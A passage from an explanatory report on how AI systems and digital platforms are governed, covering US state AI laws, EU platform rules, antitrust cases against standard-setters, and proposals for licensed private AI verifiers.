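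California has gone furthest in helping users. Since January 2026, anyone injured by a companion chatbot whose operator breaks the state's safety rules can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Another law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But the state's best-known AI law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, gives ordinary users no right to sue. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

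New York's similar law for large developers, the RAISE Act, starts in January 2027 and also does not allow private lawsuits. The state's rules for AI companions have applied since November 2025, and only the attorney general can enforce them. New York City has required an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023. This public law depends on private assessors, and it shows how weak such a law can be if nobody checks compliance. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

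In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It entitled a rejected person to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Companies objected, and the legislature postponed the law to June 2026. The legislature then appears to have replaced it with a narrower version that starts in January 2027 and keeps much of this protection. Only the attorney general can enforce either version, so an applicant whom a company ignores depends on the state to act.

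In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to pressure the states. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Congress could, but it does not appear to have done so.

### European duties on platforms

The EU's platform-to-business regulation also gives some rights to businesses that depend on private platforms. It has applied since 2020 to services that connect businesses with consumers, including app stores. A store that suspends a developer must explain why, citing specific facts. It must give 30 days' notice before closing an account and 15 days' notice of most changes to its terms. All but the smallest platforms must also run a free complaints system and name mediators.

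Under these rules, the vague termination letter Apple sent to the maker of an AI photo app would normally be inadequate. But a platform doesn't have to give notice or reasons if it can show that the developer repeatedly broke its terms. Apple gives this justification when it closes accounts for trying to evade review. The developer's protection then depends on making Apple prove the repeated violations, perhaps in court.

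The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, gives a developer six months to challenge an app's removal. The platform can't leave the decision on that challenge entirely to software. The developer can also go to an outside dispute body, whose ruling doesn't bind the platform.

These rights cover app stores much better than other chokepoints. The platform-to-business regulation excludes payment services and many advertising tools, so it wouldn't help a site that loses its card processor. It probably doesn't cover access to Gmail either, since the interface doesn't bring buyers and sellers together. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, saying that newer laws overlap with it.

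One of those newer laws, the Digital Markets Act, deals with the power of the platforms themselves. It requires Apple and Google to offer developers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to their app stores, with a way to settle disputes, and to open certain functions of their phone operating systems to rivals. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

But the Act covers only services that the Commission has designated. In 2023 the Commission decided not to designate Gmail, after Google argued that it was not an important gateway between businesses and users. That was reasonable when most people thought of Gmail as a way to send messages, which other providers also offer, but it is much less convincing now that an AI assistant needs access to the user's own mailbox. The Act's fair-access rules won't apply to Google's new terms for AI agents unless the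 Commission revisits the decision.

### When a standard-setter ends up in court

American antitrust law can apply to private standards when competitors misuse them. The leading case involved a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a boiler code that nearly every state had made law. A small rival, Hydrolevel, brought out a version with a time delay and won over an important customer in 1971.

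A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman helped plan a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman then drafted the answer, which went out under ASME's name and suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers, and Hydrolevel's business collapsed.

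In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although the society had gained nothing and its leadership had not approved the scheme. The majority reasoned that ASME had given these volunteers the power to speak in its name and was best placed to stop them from abusing that power.

The second case concerned the National Electrical Code, which a fire safety association writes and many governments adopt. A maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the association to approve its product. Steel tubing companies recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its 1980 annual meeting and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they were trying to influence a future law, which the antitrust laws allow. In *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members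 had economic reasons to restrain competition. The plastic tubing company kept a jury award of $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

Employees of Meta and Google lead the App Defense Alliance, and smaller rivals must meet its standard. If its members rewrote a requirement to keep out a competing assistant, the assistant's developer could rely on both cases. The developer would need evidence of the plan, and Hydrolevel got much of its evidence only after a newspaper story and a Senate hearing. Congress has since reduced what standards bodies that register with the government must pay, from three times the actual damage to the actual damage alone.

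These cases help much less against a company that makes its rules alone. Google didn't need a rival's agreement to write its terms for AI agents, and American courts seldom force a company to deal with its competitors. In Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple, the courts accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple's control over which apps reach the iPhone. A developer with a complaint about Gmail would therefore have to show that Google is a monopolist and that its security reasons don't justify the harm to competition. Even PharmacyChecker, which alleges an agreement among rivals, is still awaiting a ruling on whether there was a boycott.

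European data protection law has provided another way to reach a standard-setter, the online advertising trade association IAB Europe. IAB Europe writes the rules behind many of the cookie banners on European websites. The banners record a visitor's choices in a string of characters that is passed to advertisers. Since January 2024 Google, which runs the largest ad network, has required websites that show its personalised ads in Europe to use a Google-certified consent tool that follows IAB Europe's standard.

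In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, €250,000 over its standard for recording website visitors' consent choices. The association replied that it only wrote the standard and never handled visitors' data. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that it could still share responsibility for how websites record these choices, because it sets binding rules for doing so, but not automatically for what advertisers do with the data afterwards. In 2025 a Brussels court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds, but agreed with the authority on the main points and kept the fine.

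A body that set rules for how AI assistants record and share their users' consent could face similar claims, but one that only lists security controls, as the App Defense Alliance does, probably would not.

### The case for private rules

One advantage of private rules over these laws is that they can take effect sooner. Google's terms for AI agents take effect ten weeks after it published them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's high-risk rules will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

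Private rules also apply across borders. A developer in Lagos who wants access to Gmail has to meet the same security standard as one in Berlin, whereas the rights in EU and California law apply only within those jurisdictions. A company can rewrite a rule as soon as attackers find a new method, while EU lawmakers needed a new regulation to change the starting dates in an earlier one.

AI statutes also often protect users less than they appear to. Providers will assess most high-risk systems themselves, and a mail assistant will not get even that assessment. Under private certification, an outside firm at least examines how the assistant protects its users' mail.

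Courts are also too slow for most refused developers, few of whom could survive the three years that Genesco waited for a settlement. When an app fails a security check, the developer usually does best to fix the fault and resubmit within days, and a court could not offer a better remedy.

This defence is strongest when the rule is sensible and the developer has made a mistake it can fix. It is much weaker when the platform has made the mistake or the rule protects the platform's own product. In those cases the developer needs someone outside the company to decide, and the platform could arrange this without slowing down. Apple, for example, could promise a specific reason within a few days and an independent reviewer for closed accounts, and still remove a dangerous app the same afternoon.

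### Private verifiers under public supervision

Some researchers want to combine private speed with public authority. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". It works in four steps:

1. The government sets a result that AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
2. It licenses private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, to work out detailed rules and tests for achieving it.
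3. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.
4. The government checks whether the regulators' clients achieve the result, and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients don't.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better tests, and the government would need to understand only the results. Notified bodies already work partly this way, since the state licenses them, but they apply the Act's requirements and don't write their own.

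The obvious objection is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of a regulator losing its licence to prevent this, which works only if the government can measure the results of its regulation. The government can count car crashes, but it would struggle to count how often a chatbot gives subtly bad advice, and it can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging a regulator. There are also only a handful of leading AI companies, so a regulator that lost one as a client might not survive.

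Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a mathematical model, in which companies and regulators adapt to each other's behaviour, to study how the government should pay private regulators. Paying regulators only when they caught unsafe conduct worked badly in the model, because companies behaved safely while regulators were looking hard, which gave regulators less reason to keep looking. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The Gujarat experiment paid its auditors in a similar way.

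California considered a similar scheme in 2025. The original version of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary. The main incentive was that a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Critics objected more to giving certified companies protection from lawsuits than to the verifiers. If a certified chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, the certificate could have blocked the family's lawsuit, even if the verifier had missed the fault. Supporters replied that companies would not volunteer for demanding checks without something in return. That is a fair point about voluntary schemes, but app stores and card networks can already offer access to customers, which is a stronger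 incentive. A store could accept a state-approved verifier's certificate without taking away anyone's right to sue.

SB 813 did not pass in 2025 and does not appear to have become law since. Later versions of the idea call the certifiers "independent verification organisations", and Fathom, the non-profit that backed the bill, has promoted them in other states. No state appears to have a licensed AI verifier operating yet. Licensing could help refused developers a lot, because they could complain to the public authority that licensed the verifier, which a developer who fails a CASA assessment can't do.
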